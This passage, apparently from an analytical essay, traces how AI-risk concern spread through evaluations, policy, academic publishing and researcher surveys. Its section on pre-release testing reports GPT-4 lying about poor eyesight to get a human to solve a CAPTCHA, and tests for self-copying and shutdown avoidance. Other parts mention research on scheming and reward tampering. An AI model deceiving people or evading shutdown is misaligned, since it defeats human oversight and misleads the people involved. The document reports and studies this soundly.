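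The signatories most relevant to the question of spread were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google that spring to speak freely. He had assumed that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but the new language models changed his mind. His reason was technical and came from watching the technology. He was struck that many copies of a digital system can pool what each has learned, which human brains cannot do.

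Bengio is a more mixed case. He attended the Future of Life Institute's 2017 meeting at Asilomar and, by his own account, had known the arguments for years before ChatGPT led him to change his work. If persuasion by the network had been enough, it should have worked on him earlier. But when he did become alarmed, he already had arguments about what exactly to fear.

Ahmed, a critic of the movement, gives the shock a similar role. She told Overthink that when ChatGPT took off, many people on the fringes of these communities who had been sceptical suddenly became very concerned. She considers ChatGPT's public release a marketing stunt.

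### Testing models for dangerous capabilities

Testing models for dangerous capabilities before release shows how an idea changed as it passed from one institution to another. Outsiders had already audited COMPAS and face-analysis software for harm these products were causing in use. The new tests were meant to find out what an unreleased model might be able to do if it, or someone using it, tried to cause a disaster.

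The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that Christiano founded in 2021 and that relied largely on effective altruist donations, started a project on such tests in 2022. The evaluators first asked whether a model could make money, copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down, a question taken from the literature on loss of control. OpenAI and Anthropic gave them early access to GPT-4 and Claude. In one exercise, with some help from the researchers, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight and got a worker on an odd-jobs website to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. The evaluators concluded that GPT-4 could not yet survive and spread on its own.

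Personal links at this stage were very close. Christiano had run a research team at OpenAI, and Beth Barnes, who led the testing project, had also worked there. The companies let in people they already knew and trusted, and they stood to gain from an outside opinion on a model that might frighten the public. The project later became a separate organisation, METR.

Companies then built the tests into their own rules. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which certain test results would trigger stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own versions within eight months. The evaluators had promoted this kind of policy, which is another clear sign of the network's influence. But whether a model could escape had changed from a research question into a threshold in a company's release process, and the policies also covered help with biological weapons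 and hacking.

When Britain and the United States set up their AI Safety Institutes, they took up the tests for their own reasons. Officials with a background in defence or intelligence already saw biological weapons and cyberattacks as threats, independently of Bostrom's arguments. Ahmed noted that the American executive order of that autumn relied on the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry in the national interest, and so treated powerful computing rather like weapons. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, and Britain replaced it with "security".

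Legislators have since made parts of the practice mandatory. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and its definition of systemic risk includes threats to public health and fundamental rights, which brings back some of the concerns of AI ethics. California requires large developers to publish and follow their own plans for assessing catastrophic risk, which it defines by the number of casualties or the dollar value of damage. A company lawyer may now arrange a test because a statute requires it, without knowing that the practice began with a non-profit worried about machines escaping.

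So the practice became more secure at each step, while the fear that had inspired it became one item among several.

### Persuasion or a response to events?

Haas set out a demanding method for deciding whether a network had influenced policy. Researchers must compare countries and organisations where the network was active with others where it was not, examining each before, during and after the network's activity. They must also identify which realistic alternatives its influence ruled out. Researchers seldom do all this. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) complained that most work on the subject had focused narrowly on groups of scientists and on single cases.

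Governments with and without effective altruists are hard to compare on AI policy because governments copy one another. Ahmed told Hendrix that when Britain held its global summit on AI safety in 2023, many countries suddenly wanted to join the discussion. A government with no effective altruists involved might still have taken its policy from one that had several. The dates are also hard to use as evidence because ChatGPT's release, the open letters and the first AI safety institutes all came within about a year.

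Specific details can help trace how a concern spread when dates can't. Two groups responding separately to the same event will probably notice the same broad danger, but they are unlikely to invent the same odd phrase. Hendrix mentions that Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone at one of his AI forums for their "p(doom)", or estimated probability of AI catastrophe. That is rationalist slang, and it is hard to see how it could have reached the Senate except through people who used it. The test for self-copying has similar origins, but concern about hacking doesn't, because governments worried about hacking long before language models existed.

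Exposure to effective altruism's ideas is weaker evidence, as Bengio's case shows, and some organisations have encountered those ideas and rejected them. AlgorithmWatch, a European civil society group that works mainly on present and near-future harms, accepts in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that long-term risks deserve attention. But it argues that longtermism and effective altruism deal inadequately with the social and political effects of AI. Its main objection is that superintelligence takes up too much of the debate when models already in use need governing.

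The opposite error is also possible. Ahmed says she and her colleagues saw forum posts suggesting that people leave out or play down a project's connection to effective altruism. If this was common, anyone who counts only declared ties will mistake some persuasion for independent response.

Haas's own theory combines the two explanations, because it requires both a surprise and a network ready to interpret it. Belfield, who applied the theory to AI in 2020, thought that AI researchers had influence because the subject was new, policymakers would meet with them, and the terms of debate were not yet fixed. He expected the opportunity to shrink as the novelty wore off, unless breakthroughs such as language models kept producing new problems. He treated researchers on fairness and researchers on extinction as one community, which stretches Haas's definition, since they disagree about the main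 danger. But he was right that new breakthroughs would keep the opportunity open.

ChatGPT probably caused most of the alarm of 2023, and the network probably supplied the ideas for many of the things that alarmed people then did. Without ChatGPT, the evaluators might have spent years testing models for two or three companies. Officials would probably have wanted somebody to test the models even if the evaluators had not existed, but few would have thought to ask whether a model could copy itself onto another computer.

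## Has AI safety become an ordinary academic subject?

David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says most academics dismissed alignment research as "very fringe" until recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, says the subject is now "super, super hot" and that academia has no trouble finding students for it. Both were speaking to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Applications to the MATS training programme rose about twentyfold in three years. But an ordinary academic subject also has ties to neighbouring fields, an established place in universities and an accepted way of checking results, and AI safety has these only in part.

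### Who writes with whom

The field closest to AI safety is AI ethics. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Nine were general conferences on machine learning and language processing, and three specialised in ethics or security. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check every paper that contained at least one. This left 6,442 papers, of which 44.6% used only safety keywords, 45.9% only ethics keywords and 9.5% both.

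The yearly total rose from 510 papers in 2020 to 667 in 2021, 938 in 2022, 1,181 in 2023 and 1,871 in 2024. The figure for 2025 is only 1,275 because two of the largest conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, had not yet published their proceedings. Some of the rise reflects the growth of AI research overall. The ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020.

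Roytburg and Miller mainly wanted to know whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They linked any two people who had written a paper together, then measured homophily, the tendency to collaborate within one's own group, as the share of links between members of the same group. They left out authors with only one paper in the set, who were the large majority. Among the remaining 4,564 authors, homophily was 83.1%.

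That 83% looks like a strong preference for co-authors from one's own group, since random pairing would keep only about half of all links within a group. Among these authors, 1,233 had used only safety keywords and 1,003 only ethics keywords, so safety authors make up about 55% of the two groups combined. If everyone in the two groups chose co-authors at random, about 30% of links would join two safety authors (0.55 × 0.55) and about 20% would join two ethics authors (0.45 × 0.45).

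The baseline leaves out the 2,328 authors, 51% of the network, who had used keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they counted these mixed authors' links, but their rules imply that they counted some of them. If a purely safety author and a purely ethics author wrote a paper together, it would contain a word from at least one of the lists, which would make one of them a mixed author. Two pure authors from opposite sides can therefore never share a link, and homophily among pure authors alone would be 100%. The links that cross the divide must all involve mixed authors, whom the study probably assigned to whichever side they leaned towards. The separate figures for safety researchers (73.5%) and ethics researchers (68.2%) support this reading, because they combine to exactly 83.1% if there are only two groups.

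The labels also make homophily look higher than it is. If two people's only papers are a couple they wrote together on chatbots, both get their label from those papers, so their link always falls within a group. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random and by rewiring the network, but neither check corrects for this. They also didn't compare safety and ethics with other pairs of specialisms, such as computer vision and translation, whose researchers presumably rarely write together either. The divide is probably real, but the comparison of 83% with 50% exaggerates it. Half of the regular authors have used both vocabularies, so it is a little odd to call the divide a schism.

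The study's best-known finding is weaker still. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections between the two fields. The figure in the results section is instead for authors, and there 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. The concentration therefore comes mostly from the shape of the network, in which a few people write with many others, and has little to do with safety and ethics.

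Their measure of distance is more persuasive. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect a safety researcher to an ethics researcher in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. The gap is noticeable, but the two groups are hardly separate.

Keyword matching can also miss or misclassify papers. A paper that describes loss of control in words outside the keyword list never reaches the language model, and one with only a single matching word automatically counts as pure, whatever else it discusses. Roytburg and Miller also left out journals, company reports and preprints (papers posted online before any review), so their network misses collaborations that produced only those.

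### The same problems for different reasons

People can work on the same problems without writing papers together. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the problems addressed in 3,550 papers. The 1,770 ethics papers came from the two main ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, going back to 2018. No peer-reviewed conference deals exclusively with AI safety, so they gathered 1,780 safety papers from their own earlier review and from the output of 35 organisations and some individual researchers. One of them read each title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three kinds of risk.

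Ethics and safety researchers each wrote about some risks that the other group rarely discussed. Ethics researchers wrote about automated decisions that people cannot appeal, algorithms that manage workers, and companies that collect data without consent. Safety researchers wrote about agents that tamper with their own reward signals, systems that repeatedly improve themselves, and language models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer.

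Seven kinds of risk were common to both groups, including unexplainable models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Even on these, the two groups often wanted different things. If a bank uses a model to reject a loan application, an ethics researcher will typically want an explanation that the applicant can use to contest the decision, while a safety researcher will want to understand the model's inner workings well enough to prevent it from going wrong. The same technique may serve both purposes, but meeting one doesn't necessarily meet the other.

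The methods differed too. Ethics researchers frequently involved the people affected by a system in their studies, which safety researchers almost never did. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety abstracts have become more similar to ethics abstracts over the years. This may mean the fields are converging, but they warn that AI writing tools could also be making all academic prose more alike.

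The comparison is uneven because every ethics paper came from one of two conferences, while most of the safety papers came from organisations chosen for their work on safety. It could easily miss a computer scientist who wrote one safety paper, or a lawyer or philosopher who writes about AI ethics in journals. So the map describes the cores of the two fields better than their edges, where most of the overlap probably is.

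### Companies, institutes and universities

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's list of organisations is a fair guide to where safety researchers work. It includes companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, independent institutes such as METR and Redwood Research, university groups such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and the British government's AI Security Institute. Several organisations on the list have strong ties to effective altruism, but many others have no obvious ones.

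Transformer reports that companies and non-profits increasingly do work that universities might once have done. This is partly because training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, far more than any department could afford, and only the developers can examine the internals of the best closed models. Krueger said that many researchers therefore feel they have to work in industry, although some company employees report having little more access than academics do.

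Safety researchers at companies face their own restrictions. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering, and said that this influenced which projects people were willing to start. Another former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. If they are right, scientific merit only partly determines which safety papers come out of companies.

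Independent institutes avoid that pressure but need donors. American federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research, so most of these institutes rely on people who worry about very powerful AI and often have ties to effective altruism. AI safety researchers may work in the same building as their funders, whereas chemists can usually spend a whole career without meeting theirs.

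### The dispute over peer review

Many safety researchers publish first, and some only, on LessWrong, on its more selective offshoot the AI Alignment Forum, or as preprints. They defend this mainly on the grounds that it is faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may not want to spend time writing papers.

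Krueger wrote on LessWrong in 2023 that when he asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual academic venues, they tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write academic papers, or that they were too busy. Specialists in language processing have complained that newcomers to interpretability ignore the established conferences and so keep reinventing existing methods. Another group of academics compared research on scheming, in which AI models pursue hidden goals, with the attempts to teach apes language about 50 years ago, when researchers saw what they hoped to see. They pointed out that most papers claiming to find scheming came from a small, tight-knit set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon.

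The need for speed justifies posting preprints, but it doesn't justify skipping peer review. Many machine-learning researchers post a preprint and submit the same paper to a conference, which takes some effort but causes no delay. Peer review in computer science is admittedly a weak safeguard at the moment. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them use ChatGPT to write their reviews that ICML has condemned the practice in its ethics rules.

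A conference can still provide readers who do not share the author's assumptions. The Alignment Forum is poorly suited to this because its membership is restricted. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough to become a member, and newcomers are supposed to earn the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. A sceptical statistician who notices a mistake has little reason to do that just to point it out.

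These complaints describe only part of the field, however. Silva and Oduro found that 97% of the safety papers they counted appeared at general machine-learning and language conferences. By this measure, AI safety has become quite an ordinary subject, and a student can now build a career in it without joining either forum.

### An association for both fields

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) tries to bring the two fields together. Its annual conference attracts people from universities, companies, non-profits and governments. Roytburg and Miller's study appeared in the proceedings of the second conference, in 2026. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and conducted 17 interviews, recruiting most of the participants through that conference. They chose it because it draws a substantial number of technical safety researchers, unlike FAccT and AIES.

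The survey gives some support to those who hope for a merger. Of the 93 respondents, 77 identified with more than one area of research. But technical researchers worked with people from other disciplines less often than the other respondents. Most respondents came to the survey through a conference designed to mix the fields, so technical researchers elsewhere probably work with other disciplines even less.

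Some experts interviewed valued such conferences but felt that this one still reflected safety more than ethics. One of them, an academic with more than ten years' experience who works on governance, said that "the safety groups have money and presence". This was one person's view, and Bo and colleagues did not compare the two fields' budgets. Another interviewee thought the attempts to bridge the fields "didn't quite work this year". Roytburg and Miller had noticed that even the association's call for papers put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

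Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this sort of arrangement "compartmentalized coexistence", in which two groups share a venue but talk past each other. It is friendlier than what they call radical confrontation, such as when one side accuses the other of distracting from real harms. They would prefer the two groups to work together on shared problems and be open about what they can't agree on, and they mention the association as a community where this might happen.

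The funding that individual studies need also keeps the fields separate. One researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed said a typical computational paper costs under $1,000. After losing a grant, another interviewee abandoned a planned $300,000 study of how people's brains respond to working with AI. A third, whose supervisor only wanted better benchmark scores, was quietly fitting research on social questions into a doctorate that looked like ordinary computer science. Technical safety research already suits computer science departments, so it can grow there more easily than research on the people whom AI affects.

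### Old research under a new name?

The growth in papers would not be evidence that effective altruism's concern had spread if engineers who had always studied unreliable software had just started calling their work AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, seems at first to show that this happened. In November 2023 they searched two databases for papers on AI that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers connected to 11 influential works and, after reading the results, kept 383.

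The papers covered eight types of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, for example an image classifier that fails because some of its training pictures have the wrong labels. The smallest group, about undesirable behaviour by the system itself, included the few papers on extinction. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, wrote that only "a very small fraction" of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, while about two-thirds proposed or tested practical techniques. In her view, AI safety is the latest in a line of engineering disciplines that includes aviation safety and nuclear safety, and policymakers should treat it as an engineering discipline.

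But this result depends heavily on the search words. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have long used "robust" for any method that tolerates bad data, so a search for it finds a lot of work by people who have never thought about runaway AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reduced this problem by excluding papers that gave no clear safety motive, but their review is still better evidence that reliability research is large than that AI safety grew out of it. They also finished searching just before the steepest growth began.

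Silva and Oduro offer a better test of whether the growth is older research under a new name, because they put reliability research in its own category. Without it, the number of safety papers still rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, far more than expected if relabelling explained the growth. Ethics stayed at between 5% and 7% of accepted papers over the same period, and safety overtook it in 2025. The counts are inexact, but not by enough to account for this rise. When Silva and Oduro had a second language model judge how central safety was to each paper, it agreed only moderately with the first after correcting for chance.

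The rules for sorting papers matter more, because they classify an attack on an image classifier as reliability research but an attack on a language model as safety research. A researcher who switched from making image classifiers mistake one animal for another to making chatbots give forbidden answers would have changed categories without becoming any more concerned about safety. That probably happened often after ChatGPT, when the field turned to language models. The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, about when one would expect the first full wave of research on ChatGPT and its rivals to reach conferences.

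Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers fall into three areas: interpretability, attacks that test a model's defences, and training models to behave as intended. Interpretability is the largest. Researchers were trying to explain neural networks long before they called this work safety research, but Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has attributed the recent enthusiasm for one branch of interpretability to the leaders of Anthropic and to grantmakers associated with them. In a paper quoted by Transformer, Saphra and a colleague explained why some academics had joined in: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

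Most of the growth is in work on the behaviour of language models, although some is reliability research under a new name. People close to effective altruism helped to set and fund the language-model agenda, and thousands of researchers have since found it interesting or useful for their own reasons. The growth shows that effective altruism's research problems have spread. It is much weaker evidence that the fear behind them has spread, because someone who studies the inside of a language model out of fear will write much the same abstract as someone who does it for a doctorate.

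## Do AI researchers outside the movement share the worry?

Surveys of AI researchers about extinction risk have produced seemingly contradictory results. In a December 2024 survey, about half of respondents put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable at 10% or more. In a survey from the summer of that year, only 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI.

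Neither team reports separate results for people with ties to effective altruism. But both found their respondents through published papers and contacted so many people that most of them are surely not effective altruists.

### Four surveys of published researchers

Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her team writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI venues. The first two surveys covered the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and the last two added three more conferences and a journal. The fourth survey ran in December 2024, and its report, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies. It then removed people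 it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

In the first survey, respondents considered "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They estimated the probability of each of five long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median estimate of 5% for the worst outcome.

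From 2022, AI Impacts also asked about extinction more directly. Its *FAQ*, which Grace wrote to answer critics, lists three versions of the question. The general version asks how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another counts only catastrophes that result from people's inability to control advanced AI, and the third, new in 2023, sets a limit of 100 years. The team randomly assigns each respondent one version.

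| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or similar | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | over 15% | 5% (older question) | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

The median doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but the overall shift in opinion was smaller. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump that far when a fairly small number of them change their minds. The mean for the same question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions in 2024, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. In 2023, between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the question.

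The answers also aren't very consistent. In 2022 and 2023, the version about loss of control had a median of 10%, twice that of the general version. But a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI, so it can't be more likely than the general case. Respondents were randomly assigned a version, so the wording probably made the difference. Their answers about dates are even less consistent. In 2024, respondents gave even odds that machines could take over every occupation by 2098, 56 years later than their date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply.

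Grace accepts that the forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable. She thinks they are still worth having because people used to claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and the surveys show that this is false. This seems right. The exact percentages deserve little trust, but in all four surveys the typical respondent did not put the chance near zero.

These researchers don't necessarily think like effective altruists. In the 2016 survey, only 29% thought the argument for an intelligence explosion, Good's idea that machines would design ever better machines, was more likely than not to be broadly correct, and 50% thought it unlikely. In 2023, 68% thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to have good results than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Most of the researchers seem to regard AI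 as a promising technology that could conceivably go very wrong.

AI researchers increasingly want more work on safety. The share who wanted it to have a higher priority rose from 47% in 2016 to 72% in 2024. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported 68% from a separate survey of machine-learning researchers. But that survey described AI safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which few engineers would oppose. When asked in 2024 which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of researchers chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

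### The criticism of AI Impacts

AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. After the 2023 survey, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that this funding had led some researchers to suspect the movement of influencing the questions. Grace replied that she could "probably denounce EA or something", and pointed out that she had written at length about the arguments against expecting extinction.

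Her later FAQ gives two more answers. She says money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please any particular donor. And much of the money pays respondents $50 each, to attract people who wouldn't otherwise reply. The first answer is weaker, because such work may be easy to fund mainly for people whom effective altruist donors already trust. In any case, donors can't change what respondents write, so funding could distort the result only through the questions or the choice of people to survey, and outsiders can examine both.

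Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. The second objection is fair for the question about five long-run effects, but weaker for the extinction questions, which refer only to future advances in AI.

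Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it, complaining that it mentioned extinction without specifying how it would come about. But the version of the question that came closest to naming a mechanism, loss of control, got higher answers than the general version, so omitting a mechanism probably didn't inflate the answers.

The format of the answer may matter more. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which the FAQ discusses, one group of respondents saw examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before giving their estimates in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those from the usual question. Grace replies that nobody has repeated this result, as far as she knows, and that someone who means 0.0001% would round it to 0% or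 1%, not to 5%. Her second point is persuasive for people who have a definite number in mind, but many respondents may not have one until a survey asks for it.

The survey question also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, and Grace concedes that respondents may mostly have had outcomes other than extinction in mind. Headlines saying that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore went beyond what respondents were asked.

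### Who replied and who didn't

A survey on a frightening subject can easily attract people who are already frightened. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme example from Harvard, where the audience had chosen to attend a discussion of whether AI might end humanity. Before the event, their mean answer to an adapted version of the general question was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023.

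AI Impacts tries to avoid this by keeping its invitation vague. In 2023 the email described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. But one reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) still objected that researchers who weren't concerned might never have opened the survey. Grace's team has several checks that bear on this:

- Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, so few can have left in annoyance at the questions about extinction.
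- Only 10.3% said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Professional safety researchers would nearly all give that answer, so they can't have been much more than a tenth of the sample.
- Among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought, the median was 5%, the same as for everyone.

Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues also report, in the journal version of the 2023 paper, that most groups replied at similar rates. However, women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often, but gave higher estimates of the risk.

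The third check is the most useful for judging whether concern has spread beyond effective altruism. Someone who can barely remember thinking about superhuman machines is unlikely to have attended the movement's reading groups. The check rules out the possibility that committed safety researchers produced the 5% median, but among people who have hardly considered the subject, the more nervous ones may still be more likely to reply.

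In 2024, 1,489 people answered a survey question about extinction, and about 760 of them gave a chance of 10% or more. Those 760 were less than 4% of everyone invited. Saying that half of AI researchers hold this view assumes that the nine-tenths who didn't answer resemble those who did, which is unknown. If only 20% of those who didn't answer would have given a chance that high, the true share would be about 23%, still far more people than effective altruism could account for.

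*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, warns that such surveys may also lean the other way, by overrepresenting people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that AI Impacts still left out the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES. So a survey series cited for the views of "AI researchers" mostly omits those who study the harm AI already does, unless they also publish at the venues it covers.

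### Why only 3% name extinction

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) let researchers write down their own concerns. The team, at University College London, collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. In June and July 2024, it invited a random 99,516 of them to take part. The final analysis covers 4,260 people in 92 countries, 77% of whom worked at universities or research organisations.

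The key question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Researchers sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Roughly 110 people, or 3%, mentioned existential risk.

This sample has its own weaknesses. The team's reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. Only 4.3% of those invited were included in the final analysis, a lower rate than in any AI Impacts survey. Grace also criticised O'Donovan and colleagues for excluding a fifth of the completed forms, though her own fourth survey later excluded 23% of its replies, for a stated reason.

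The gap between 3% and 51% would remain even with better sampling, because one survey asked for researchers' main worry and the other asked for probabilities. If 40 of 100 researchers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or higher, 37 of those 40 might still be more worried about something they can already see, such as fraud or fake videos. Only the other three would name extinction as their main worry. The same 100 people would then produce a figure of 3% in the first survey and 40% in the second.

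The fourth AI Impacts survey shows the same pattern within a single group of respondents. Half of these researchers put the chance of something like extinction at 10% or more, but they were much more likely to worry about misinformation. Asked how much concern various scenarios for the next 30 years deserved, 83% said that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said so of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

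The two results are compatible but strange together, because we would expect someone who saw a 10% chance of disaster to worry mainly about that. Some respondents may not take their own 10% estimate very seriously, or may have been thinking of a distant future or of a loss of power much less serious than death. Others may not rank problems by multiplying probability by the number of lives at stake, as effective altruists usually do. If so, they agree with the movement that the danger is real but disagree that it should come first.

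O'Donovan and colleagues go further and treat the 3% as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative risks. They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology. But the answers were split among so many categories that almost every worry looks minor. Bias got 4.5%, privacy 4.0% and inequality 3.8%, and these figures don't show that AI researchers dismiss the main subjects of AI ethics. Alignment and control was a separate category, also with 4.0%, and it would cover much of what AI safety researchers study.

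*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 international experts to choose their top three concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24 risks. The most popular choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%. Power centralisation got 23.5%, and dangerous capabilities got 21.6%.

The answers to the London survey's other questions better support "normal technology". Only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 87% thought the benefits were greater or the two were in balance. Their top three from a list of possible harms were disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime, as they were for the British public. A separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues describe as more robust than the AI Impacts survey, suggests why people's answers can differ so much between questions.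 The largest group (40.9%) saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, and only 9.5% were sceptics.

### Do the doubters know the arguments?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey on why some experts dismiss catastrophic risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, and 111 replied. He asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, then had them rate their agreement with nine statements.

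Their answers tended to fall into two groups. Some saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, while others expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, including a drive to preserve itself. The first group knew less about AI safety. Bostrom's argument about why machines would avoid being switched off is called instrumental convergence, and 63% of the whole sample had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The abstract says only 21% had heard of it, which can't be right if the other 37% knew at least a little about it.) Field concludes that people communicating AI safety should start by explaining its basic concepts.

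This assumes that learning the ideas makes people worry, but worried people could just as well be the ones who seek out the ideas. Similarly, people who know the vocabulary of astrology best are more likely than average to believe in it, but we wouldn't expect teaching the terms to everyone else to make them believe.

Field's sample makes the problem worse, because he recruited most of its safety researchers through a fellowship for people who already wanted to work on AI safety. They knew the terms and were worried, so including them would produce a link between knowledge and worry even if the other respondents showed none. There were also very few of them, probably seven, since their average scores on all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh.

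In the AI Impacts data, familiarity seems to have little effect, if any. Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines rated the risk of extinction about the same as other respondents did, or somewhat higher. If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of scepticism, the difference would probably be larger in a sample 25 times the size of Field's, although thinking about the subject isn't the same as knowing its literature.

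Most respondents in his survey didn't know what instrumental convergence was, but 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many of them evidently reached that view without learning the movement's vocabulary. They may not hold it strongly, though. 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

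### The field's leaders and everyone else

In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Most of them worked on this danger professionally, so their answers reflect the views of a group selected for concern.

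The leaders' median is two and a half times that of the researchers in AI Impacts' fourth survey, but the comparison is rough. The summit's question had a deadline, which should lower the answers, but it covered every cause of extinction, not only AI, which should raise them. The overlap between the groups is more surprising. About a quarter of the ordinary researchers gave a chance of 25% or more, at or above the typical leader's answer, while a quarter of the leaders gave 14% or less.

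The leaders also slightly favoured putting less of the movement's effort into AI that escapes human control. Of the 59 leaders, 43 wanted more effort put into the risk of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Their view is close to that of the wider research community, since around 70% of the researchers in AI Impacts' fourth survey thought that authoritarian control of populations deserved substantial or extreme concern.

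Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and heard similar fears. The most common concerns included power concentration and progress speeding up out of public view. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at the leading companies. If that is typical, the AI Impacts survey may understate concern across the profession, because company researchers publish less than they used to and so receive fewer invitations to take part.

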